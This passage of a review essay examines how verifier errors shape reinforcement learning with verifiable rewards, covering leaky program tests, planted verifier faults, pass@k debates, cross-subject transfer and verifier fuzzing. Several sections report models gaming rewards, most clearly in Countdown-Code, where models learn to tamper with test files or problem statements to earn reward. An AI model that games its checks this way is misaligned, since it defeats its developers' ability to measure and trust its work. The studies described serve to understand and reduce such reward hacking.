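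*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes two other estimates, which differ. One group found little loss with up to 40% of labels flipped. Another found more damage but could undo it with a correction that amounts to changing the learning rate.

The pattern of errors seems to matter as well as the rate. At an error rate of 10%, the final score was 88.3% when all results for a problem were reversed together and 85.2% when individual test results were reversed at random, although the second figure comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score in training was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% with real tests. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differ in both how often they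 err and where, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the rate or the pattern of errors caused the loss.

### The same error rate with a different result

Plesner and colleagues caution that their random errors do not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. Egashira and colleagues define an error as random if, once we know whether a response is correct, nothing else about the problem or the response affects the chance of a wrong verdict, and as systematic otherwise. For example, a verifier that accepts any answer close to the right one makes systematic errors. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change, because the model may learn to produce the responses that trigger them.

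Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of the wrong ones. J is then 0.95, so Rad and colleagues' formula predicts near-perfect accuracy. That prediction is right if the errors are random. But suppose the accepted wrong responses all give the same answer, which makes up 3.5% of all responses at the start. If training removes the rejected responses, as it does at the KL optimum, that answer's share rises to 3.5/33.5, or about 10%. The verifier accepts every remaining wrong response, so its false-positive rate is now 100% and J has fallen to zero.

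Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift during training, in which case J gives only the current direction. If the errors are systematic, J measured before training is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

### What leaky tests reward in practice

Errors in program tests are systematic. The tests try only a few inputs, so a wrong program can pass, and it will pass every time. Rajan (2026) found that 25% to 28.5% of audited tasks in two public collections accept at least one wrong solution. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined what happens when models train on tests like these. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

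Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks under two rewards. The leaky reward used the original tests, about three per task, while the hardened reward used about 105 automatically generated tests per task from a related project, MBPP+. Both setups had the same tasks, random seeds and computing budget, with five runs of 400 steps each and no KL penalty.

The leaky reward paid out 8.37 percentage points more than the hardened one. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 8.82% of responses in the leaky runs and account for nearly all of the difference. (The paper calls this 8.82% of rewarded responses in one passage and 8.82% of all the responses in another. Its counts fit the second description, and the share among rewarded responses was about 15%.)

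Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 of these false positives under written rules and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs, time limits or extra tests that reject correct code. Because the false positives cluster on a few tasks, the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. The estimate fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang revised the rules to excuse more programs. The same audit gave 45.37% and 62.78% for two other small models.

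Although the leaky runs earned more reward, they scored 0.20 points lower than the hardened runs on held-out tasks graded with the extra tests. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. However, training with either reward improved the model by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on these tasks, so a flawed reward had little improvement to reduce. The experiment is therefore better evidence that leaky tests inflate the training reward than that they are harmless.

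### Selection or learning?

Zhang's evidence suggests that training inherits false positives rather than amplifying them. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The pattern was also stable task by task, so opposite changes on easy and hard tasks do not explain the steady average. False positives also did not grow in longer, 800-step runs with the two other models, although one of the two tests was too weak to detect a moderate rise.

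Zhang also checked whether 11 errors that recurred during training existed beforehand. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Nine of the 11 were at least as common in this sample as among the false positives after training, though a different way of averaging reduced the count to seven. Training had raised the number of responses that earned rewards but had not taught new kinds of mistake.

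This lack of growth occurred even though, in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted response, every accepted response was a false positive, so all the positive reinforcement went to suspect programs. But the wrong programs varied a great deal. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so training had no single program to reinforce repeatedly.

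Because the errors were already present, an audit that used little compute could find most of them before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the base model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this measure and the share of false positives in training was 0.80. On tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

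The comparison on held-out tasks and the success of the audit are preregistered results. Zhang worked out the share of truly wrong programs and the explanation by selection after seeing the data, so these results are exploratory. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find errors that these never produced.

### When systematic errors stop or reverse learning

Egashira and colleagues deliberately built errors into a verifier to compare many kinds of error on one task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that training with a perfect verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

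| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Delay, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Plateau below the normal result |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse to nearly zero |

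Rejecting correct answers did little lasting damage, because the model could learn to avoid whatever caused the rejection. When the verifier rejected all correct answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. This works only if the verifier accepts correct answers in some other form. If it rejected every answer on some topic, the model would have no signal to learn from on that topic.

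Accepting wrong answers was worse. By about step 50, the verifier that accepted approximate answers was rewarding nearly every wrong response. Nearly every advantage was then zero, so learning stopped. The model was still fairly accurate, because getting close to an answer takes much the same work as getting it exactly right.

The two keywords led to different results because each usually accompanies a different kind of answer. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly put it before an ordinary, correct calculation, while models that learned to write "python" produced something that looked like code, followed by an invented output.

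Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct, and a perfect verifier would give it an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If a trigger appears in the correct rollout and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58. If it appears only in wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

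They then trained OLMo3-7B with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage often became more common along with correct answers, and training plateaued too. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded. Each phrase had only one training run, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

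This may also explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose when Shao and colleagues rewarded it only for the word "python". That model's answers were more often correct when they included code, so the keyword would have had a positive conditional advantage. The same reward loophole can help one model and harm another, depending on how each model behaves when exploiting it.

The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. The clearest case is a verifier that accepted approximate answers only if they erred in one direction, either too high or too low. At the start, it accepted about half as many wrong answers as the verifier that allowed errors in both directions, so its J was higher. Yet training with it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

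These experiments show that training can exploit systematic errors in the check, while it rarely exploits random ones. They don't establish how often real verifiers have errors this easy to trigger, because the researchers chose each error pattern by hand and used a single arithmetic task.

### An exploit that works on every problem

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code, a programming task, to study cheating. The model has to combine some numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its solution into a small program, which comes with a file that tests it. The model can also earn the reward by tampering with the test or the problem statement, but it must find this loophole for itself. Because the correct result is easy to compute, the researchers could measure the true success rate separately from the reward.

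Eight models were first trained with reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the real task, even though the loophole was open throughout.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. As developers often do, they had kept only the solutions that passed the tests. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not solve a problem, and cheating solutions that passed the tests stayed in the data. About 1.2% of the examples, or roughly 190, contained an exploit.

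The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Within 100 steps, most of the models that had previously resisted began to cheat. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of their responses, but Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

A follow-up experiment varied the share of bad examples within a fixed set of 2,000. Cheating appeared sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%. Llama3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time in all three cases. The 5% set had only 100 bad examples, fewer than in the first experiment, so the proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number.

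As cheating increased, some models also stopped producing correct solutions they could find before, so their true success rate fell while the reward rose. The examples influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, tampered almost exclusively with the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen none, changed the problem instead.

Countdown-Code supports parts of both accounts. In most cases the exploit came from the base model or its fine-tuning, as inheritance predicts, but reinforcement learning made an almost absent behaviour the usual one. Zhang's leaky tests had no such effect. One difference is that tampering with the test works on every Countdown problem, whereas a wrong program that passes one MBPP task's leaky tests is useless on the next task.

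### One wrong answer for each problem, or one for all

Li and colleagues tested whether this difference matters, using the tiny multiplication model described earlier. The check accepted one wrong answer for each of the 64 problems, so its error rate stayed the same. The researchers changed only how many problems shared a wrong answer, from each problem having its own to all 64 having the same one.

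When the check accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut the share of accepted errors from 12.8% to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average, and true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%.

The ten runs behind the second average varied widely, with final shares of 2%, 6%, 6%, 8%, 8%, 14%, 17%, 20%, 22% and 56%. The median, 11%, is below the starting value, and so is the average without the run that reached 56%. At these settings, sharing the wrong answer clearly prevented training from removing it, but there is no good evidence that it made the error more common than before.

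Other training settings clearly amplified the wrong answer. The table shows how much its share of accepted responses changed from the starting value, in percentage points.

| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, main setting | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, three times the learning rate | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with eight rollouts | −10.3 | +66.3 |

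With plain gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, the shared wrong answer took over completely and true accuracy fell to zero. With Adam's two largest learning rates, training amplified even wrong answers that only one problem accepted. At every learning rate where training worked properly, widely shared errors still ended higher than isolated ones.

### Why sharing matters

A model uses the same parameters for all problems, so an update on one problem changes its answers to others. Suppose that it gives a particular wrong answer equally often on every problem, and that a share u of the problems accept it. Let V be the pass rate. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an accepted response has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has −V. The average push on the wrong answer is then

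u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

When the check on one problem accepts a shortcut answer, training makes that answer more likely on every problem, and a rejection makes it less likely. If the checks on half the problems accept it, the answer becomes more common while the pass rate is below 50% and less common after that. If the checks on all the problems accept it, training never makes it less common.

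Li and colleagues derive a more general version in which u weights each problem by how often the model gives the wrong answer and how strongly that problem's updates affect the others. They warn that it describes only one of several influences, and that others are about as large.

Their experiments are evidence that shared parameters play a role. When they gave each problem its own copy of the same network, the number of problems on which the check accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered. When the check accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy, while the shared network reached 84.0%.

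Whether training exploits an error also depends on where the base model already gives the wrong answer. In the main experiment, earlier supervised training had taught the model to give each wrong answer mainly on the problems where the check accepted it. When the check accepted an answer on a quarter of the problems, those problems accounted for 68% of the probability the model assigned to that answer. In another experiment, the base model gave the shared answer about equally often on all problems, and training suppressed it unless the check accepted it on every problem.

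Two verifiers with equal error rates can therefore need different repairs. Li and colleagues started from a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one shared across problems and one specific to that problem. They then removed one kind or the other, which eliminated 64 accepted errors in either case. Removing the shared answer led to a true accuracy of 98.7%, compared with 90.9% for removing the specific ones. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 38.

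Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree. Zhang's false positives were specific to each task, while the exploits in Countdown-Code worked on all of them. The keywords that Egashira and colleagues used also passed on every problem, as did listing the examples in the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues. With random errors, no particular wrong answer passes consistently, so the problems have no exploit in common.

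The explanation is plausible but not established. Nobody has measured the weighted share u for any of these language models, and the studies also differ in other ways, such as how much the models learned at all. The multiplication model matches Zhang's results only imperfectly, since its isolated errors declined while those in Zhang's main runs stayed level. Models also don't always adopt an exploit that works everywhere. Six of the eight models trained on Countdown-Code without fine-tuning didn't adopt one. A model has to produce an exploit at least occasionally before training can reward it.

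The tiny multiplication model is very different from a reasoning model. Its answers are two digits long, and the researchers planted the errors in advance. Its shared error is the same pair of digits on every problem, whereas in a real model a shared error would more often be the same faulty method, which gives different answers on different problems.

### What this implies for solution templates

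A solution template is a way of answering that many problems share. If the mechanism carries over to large models, training should favour a template that the verifier accepts across most of a narrow problem set. This is an inference from the small experiments, and no one has tested it on a large model.

Suppose a template gives the right answer on 80% of the problems in a narrow training set, and the model uses it equally often on all of them. By the simple formula, training reinforces the template until the pass rate reaches 80%. Suppose the developer then adds other kinds of problem, so that the template works on only 20% of the set. Training now discourages the template once the pass rate exceeds 20%. Widening the range of problems could therefore make the model use the template less, even though the verifier still checks only the final answer.

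The effect would be smaller if the model learned to recognise which problems the template works on. It would then use the template mainly on those problems, so failures on others would do little to discourage its use. This is close to what happened in the main multiplication experiment, and it may be common in mathematics, where familiar wording can trigger a familiar method.

To test this inference, researchers would have to train two copies of the same large model, one on a narrow problem set and one on a broad set. Both sets would need the same verifier and the same number of problems that the template solves. Researchers would then compare how often each copy uses the template on problems where the template fails.

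## When does training on narrow rewards build ability that transfers?

Training with a reward that checks only final answers can still produce gains that transfer. When Yao and colleagues changed the numbers in competition problems, most of the gain from RLVR remained. The model that Alam and Rastogi rewarded only for counting activities also became much better at scheduling them. But these results don't show whether training gave the models new abilities or made them use old ones more reliably, and they provide little evidence about other subjects.

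Reliability is valuable because most people ask a question once and want the right answer. But if RLVR can only make a base model's rare successes common, longer training will stop helping once it has done that. The evidence suggests that RLVR mostly improves reliability on mathematics the base model already handles fairly well, and that it can add more where the base model has had little training. Some of the improvement also carries over from mathematics to other subjects.

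### Better on average, with fewer problems solved

Researchers usually use pass@k to try to distinguish new ability from improved reliability. If the trained model solves a problem that the base model never solves in hundreds of attempts, training has probably added new ability.

Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. The base model solves five of them in 40% of its attempts and the other five in 2%. After training, it solves the first five in 90% of attempts, one of the harder five in 30%, and the remaining four in 0.1%.

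| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 48% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 64 | 86% | 62% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 69% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves more than twice as many problems as the base model. But when each model gets 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly all of them, while the trained model misses about three in ten.

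The trained model also became 15 times as likely to solve one of the hard problems, but this barely raises pass@256, because the base model already solved that problem at least once in 256 attempts about 99% of the time. A fall in pass@256 therefore shows that the model has lost access to some solutions, but it may still have learned something from training.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models when they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions that other teams had trained on mathematics with GRPO. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter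 base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and visual reasoning.

On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but that its abilities remain bounded by the base model's.

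Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked which problems a model gained or lost the ability to solve during training. In one run, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. By the end, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Sampling noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

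*The Invisible Leash?* also compares DAPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% and the fine-tuned one 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model scored 55.1%, below the base model's 63.2%, while the fine-tuned one reached 66.9%. The training problems therefore don't explain the DAPO model's loss. Fine-tuning has an advantage because its worked solutions can show a model methods it would rarely find by itself.

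### Are the base model's extra successes real?

A model is more likely to guess the right answer when it gets more attempts. Even on AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, a model that guessed blindly would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of the base models' lead at large k could therefore be luck.

To check whether lucky guesses explain the base model's lead, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, and to five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024. Six problems are very few, but the lead also appears in programming, where a wrong guess is unlikely to pass all the tests, so luck doesn't explain all of it.

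*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and sound reasoning. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR training. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times.

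On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and answers in freer forms.

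The result depends on the judge, whose errors add up over many attempts. A judge that wrongly approves 5% of flawed solutions has a 64% chance of approving at least one of 20 such solutions. These false approvals help whichever model reaches more right answers through flawed reasoning, probably the base model, so they would tend to hide the gap between the models. False rejections are more worrying, because a judge that rejected sound but untidy solutions could create a gap by penalising the base model's style. The trained model still scored highly when every judgment of a solution had to be favourable, but the judgments could all share a bias toward tidy solutions.

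### Why sound reasoning usually gains

Wen and colleagues explain that checking only the final answer can still favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning earns more reward on average if it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. For example, if a model reasons soundly 20% of the time, and sound reasoning is right in 90% of cases and unsound reasoning in 10%, the pass rate is 26%. In a large group of rollouts, where the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.44, the average GRPO advantage is (0.90 − 0.26)/0.44 ≈ +1.46 for sound reasoning and (0.10 − 0.26)/0.44 ≈ −0.36 for unsound reasoning.

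This argument is correct but puts all unsound reasoning into one category. A particular unsound solution template that gives the right answer 80% of the time would have an average advantage of about +1.23, so training would strengthen it too. Training can therefore make reasoning sounder overall while reinforcing the shortcuts that work most often. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce a base model's wrong habits if those habits often lead to right answers.

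When they trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose throughout training, on both easy and hard training questions. This suggests that flawed solutions become less common. Ding and colleagues got different results from Ye and colleagues on this point, and this run is useful evidence because it used the same questions and the same judge throughout. However, it is a single run, and the average covered a changing set of questions because the model kept getting its first right answers to more of the hard ones. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial part of its reasoning was still unsound.

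### Problems gained, lost and trained for too long

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute much of the loss at large k to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Suppose one of eight rollouts on a problem is right. If the model's true success rate is 1 in 8, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

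1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶

which differs from 1 by about one part in a quadrillion. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but can't noticeably improve pass@256. It can still concentrate probability on a few favoured solutions, and because all problems share the same parameters, this may make rare solutions to other problems even rarer.

One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Training beyond epoch 5 added little. By epoch 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench had risen only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 had fallen from 75.2% to 70.6%.

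Chen and colleagues argue that the fall in the number of problems solved hides real gains. On AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench together, the base model solved 711 problems at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. After training, the model solved 38 of those 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Their own noise calculation makes the gains look doubtful. If a model's true success rate hasn't changed and it succeeds once across two sets of 256 attempts, that success has a 50% chance of falling in the second set. If it succeeds five times, the chance that all five fall in the second set is only about 3%. Of the 38 gained problems, 3 had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 lost ones. Three among nearly 1,000 problems could easily be chance, so this experiment is much stronger evidence for the losses than for the gains.

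In a second, more persuasive experiment, updating the model only on problems with no right answers in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. The problems with no right answers aren't all beyond the model, since it has a 66% chance of failing all eight rollouts on a problem it solves 5% of the time. When every rollout is wrong, the update can only make those responses less likely. The improvement may therefore come from trying a wider variety of solutions rather than from learning a new method.

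The loss of variety is avoidable. Chen and colleagues gave most weight in training to problems with few or no successes, which raised pass@1 on Minerva from 24.4% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at about 81%. They ran each method only once and used the same 7-billion-parameter model throughout.

Variety may also help later training. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training models first for pass@k and then for pass@1. The second stage brought large gains in single-attempt accuracy on puzzles and questions with images.

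### Room to learn

The disagreement about new ability may come partly from the tasks that researchers chose. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled what its models were trained on before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when the earlier training had covered the task only lightly and the new problems were at the edge of the model's competence, neither too easy nor too hard. Ordinary pretraining data covers mathematics and programming heavily, so one would least expect pass@k at large k to improve in those subjects.

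*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved before pretraining has finished. Without fine-tuning first, this raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning made answers more reliable but didn't extend what the model could solve. The same reward can therefore have either effect, depending on what the model has already learned.

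Results from *K2-Think* (2025) support the same conclusion. Its developers applied the same training recipe to Qwen2.5-32B and to a heavily fine-tuned version of it. The base model gained nearly 40 points on AIME 2024, while the fine-tuned one gained about 5. The developers suspect that fine-tuning had made the model less able to explore other strategies. But fine-tuning may also have already produced some of the gains that reinforcement learning would otherwise have made, so the smaller improvement alone doesn't show that the model explored less.

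A short training run on a familiar task may teach a model very little. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, judged by its most probable response. The base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of sampled attempts, and solved all 29 at least once within 64 attempts. Most of the early internal change concerned formatting. About 86% of the growth in the internal features that training strengthened occurred in the first 50 steps, while changes associated with reasoning built up more slowly. The paper concludes that short training mainly brings out existing ability, but that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve.

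### Longer training on more kinds of task

With ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), NVIDIA researchers tried to get past the base model's limits by training for much longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems of five kinds. They periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest version of the trained model, so that the penalty stopped pulling the model back towards its starting point.

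| Kind of task | Training problems | Average gain in pass@1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 14.7 |
| Programming | 24,000 | 13.9 |
| Science | 25,000 | 25.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | 54.8 |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | 18.1 |

The puzzles come from programs that can generate endless new examples, so the model can't have memorised the answers to the test puzzles. But it had trained on puzzles from the same 96 tasks, so the 54.8-point gain is good evidence that it learned to solve these types of puzzle and weaker evidence that it would do better on an unfamiliar type.

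*The Invisible Leash?* tests two of the resulting models with at least 1,024 attempts per question. Four of its eight authors also wrote the original ProRL paper, which had claimed that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Across 3,404 questions, the newer model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model did solve. Of the 48 new successes, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the idea that training adds more on tasks that pretraining covered less.

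Results for individual puzzles show how varied the effects were:

- On a hard graph-colouring task, accuracy with one attempt rose from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle.
- On a task about counting legs, accuracy with one attempt rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained one only 30%.
- On three tasks, including a different graph-colouring problem, the trained model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

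Larger models trained by other teams lost fewer questions, but their losses still outnumbered their gains. Two of these models, both with 14 billion parameters, lost 23 questions each, while one gained 8 and the other gained 16. These tests compare complete training recipes, so they can't separate the effect of training length from the effect of the task mixture.

These results also leave open whether training on a wider range of tasks makes shortcuts rarer. The gains in *Scaling Up RL* are average scores, which would include points earned through any shortcut that passes the check. *Scaling Up RL* argues that clear criteria for correctness ensure genuine progress in reasoning, but this doesn't hold as a general rule. In earlier experiments on train puzzles, a list of examples could pass a clear check. The available results show that a broad mixture of tasks can raise average scores in many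 areas at once, but not that a single-subject run of the same length would have done worse.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer more directly by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, using the same problems but different methods. One copy learned from a larger model's worked solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. Another learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks in each group.

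| Benchmarks | Base model | Trained on worked solutions | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and factual errors | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for the GRPO model in the second row, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

Both models improved in mathematics, but the model trained on worked solutions lost more than half of its average score on the last group. The GRPO model improved in all three groups, which is encouraging because its reward checked only the answers to mathematics problems.

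The size of the transfer is less certain. Two thirds of the GRPO model's gain in the second row comes from one planning benchmark, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The model trained on worked solutions reached 68.6% on the same benchmark. The low starting score and the large jumps with both methods suggest that the base model had trouble with the answer format. Without that benchmark, the average rises from 36.6% to 46.2% with GRPO and to 37.5% with training on worked solutions. A more cautious estimate of the transfer is about 10 points, compared with a gain of 26 points in mathematics.

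The gain in programming is particularly useful evidence because a program has to pass tests, so neat presentation is not enough. The GRPO model's programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the score of the model trained on worked solutions fell to 21.9%. Some of this gain could still come from the base model failing to format its code as expected.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 released models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than those trained on written solutions. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence, because the released models also differ in other ways, such as size and data. But it covers only one base model and doesn't establish that every kind of supervised training causes such losses.

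A likely reason for the difference is that GRPO learns from the model's own responses, so it can improve the model without changing its usual behaviour much. The researchers found that GRPO changed word probabilities less than supervised training did. In mathematics, the words it affected most were logical connectors such as "But" and "So". These small changes help explain why the model kept its other abilities, but they are a weaker explanation for its improvement in programming. Habits such as checking a step or reconsidering an assumption may help in both subjects, but the word counts alone don't show that the model used them well.

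Training on narrow rewards doesn't always build ability that transfers. Wen and colleagues found no improvement on Minerva in the trained model they tested, and *Tulu 3* reports that average scores across subjects typically fell in its narrow training runs. The Qwen3 experiment shows that narrow rewards can produce useful transfer, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### New and unsolved problems

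Most of these experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly from 2025. Frontier models now solve problems for which recall is a much less plausible explanation. One test is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

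Epoch AI had by then corrected the set, which now has 43 problems instead of 50, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But a score of 97.6% means 42 of the 43 problems were solved, and the corrections couldn't plausibly account for most of the rise. FrontierMath problems have known answers, so outsiders can't entirely rule out a leak.

Open problems have no known published answer for a model to recall, though an older paper may occasionally contain an overlooked solution. In Epoch AI's fixed-budget run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Unless both had overlooked solutions, the model found at least one solution that it couldn't have copied. The 66 failures show that such successes are still uncommon when attempts or computation are limited.

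ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of small, game-like interactive environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference comes from the harness, so even a score on unfamiliar tasks depends on more than what the model learned in training.

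These results are hard to reconcile with the view that frontier progress comes mainly from memorising benchmark answers. They can't settle the pass@k dispute, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-6 Astra with its base model. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, so we can't tell whether the ability came from rewards for final answers, checks on whole proofs, more pretraining or a combination of these.

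## What reduces the inflation, and what does it cost?

Most remedies change the reward so that it tests more of the intended ability. Developers can repair the answer check, judge the reasoning, audit a sample of responses, vary the problems or demand a formal proof. These measures require compute or expert labels, or reduce coverage. Judging the reasoning also introduces a learned judge, whose mistakes can be exploited in training just like those of an answer-checking program.

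### Testing the verifier before training

The remedy that takes the fewest resources is to look for faults in the verifier before training a model on it. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts fuzzing, a software testing technique that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote simple tasks and generated responses already known to be right or wrong, such as one that mentions the correct number but gives a different final answer. Ray then ran both the verifier under test and a stricter one on every response. A response that the first accepted and the second rejected points to a likely fault for a developer to inspect.

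Ray planted the faults in the main experiment. A mathematics verifier that took the first number it found accepted 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more exactly cut it to zero. These rates help a developer decide what to repair first, but they don't measure how often real verifiers fail, because they come from planted faults and hand-made cases.

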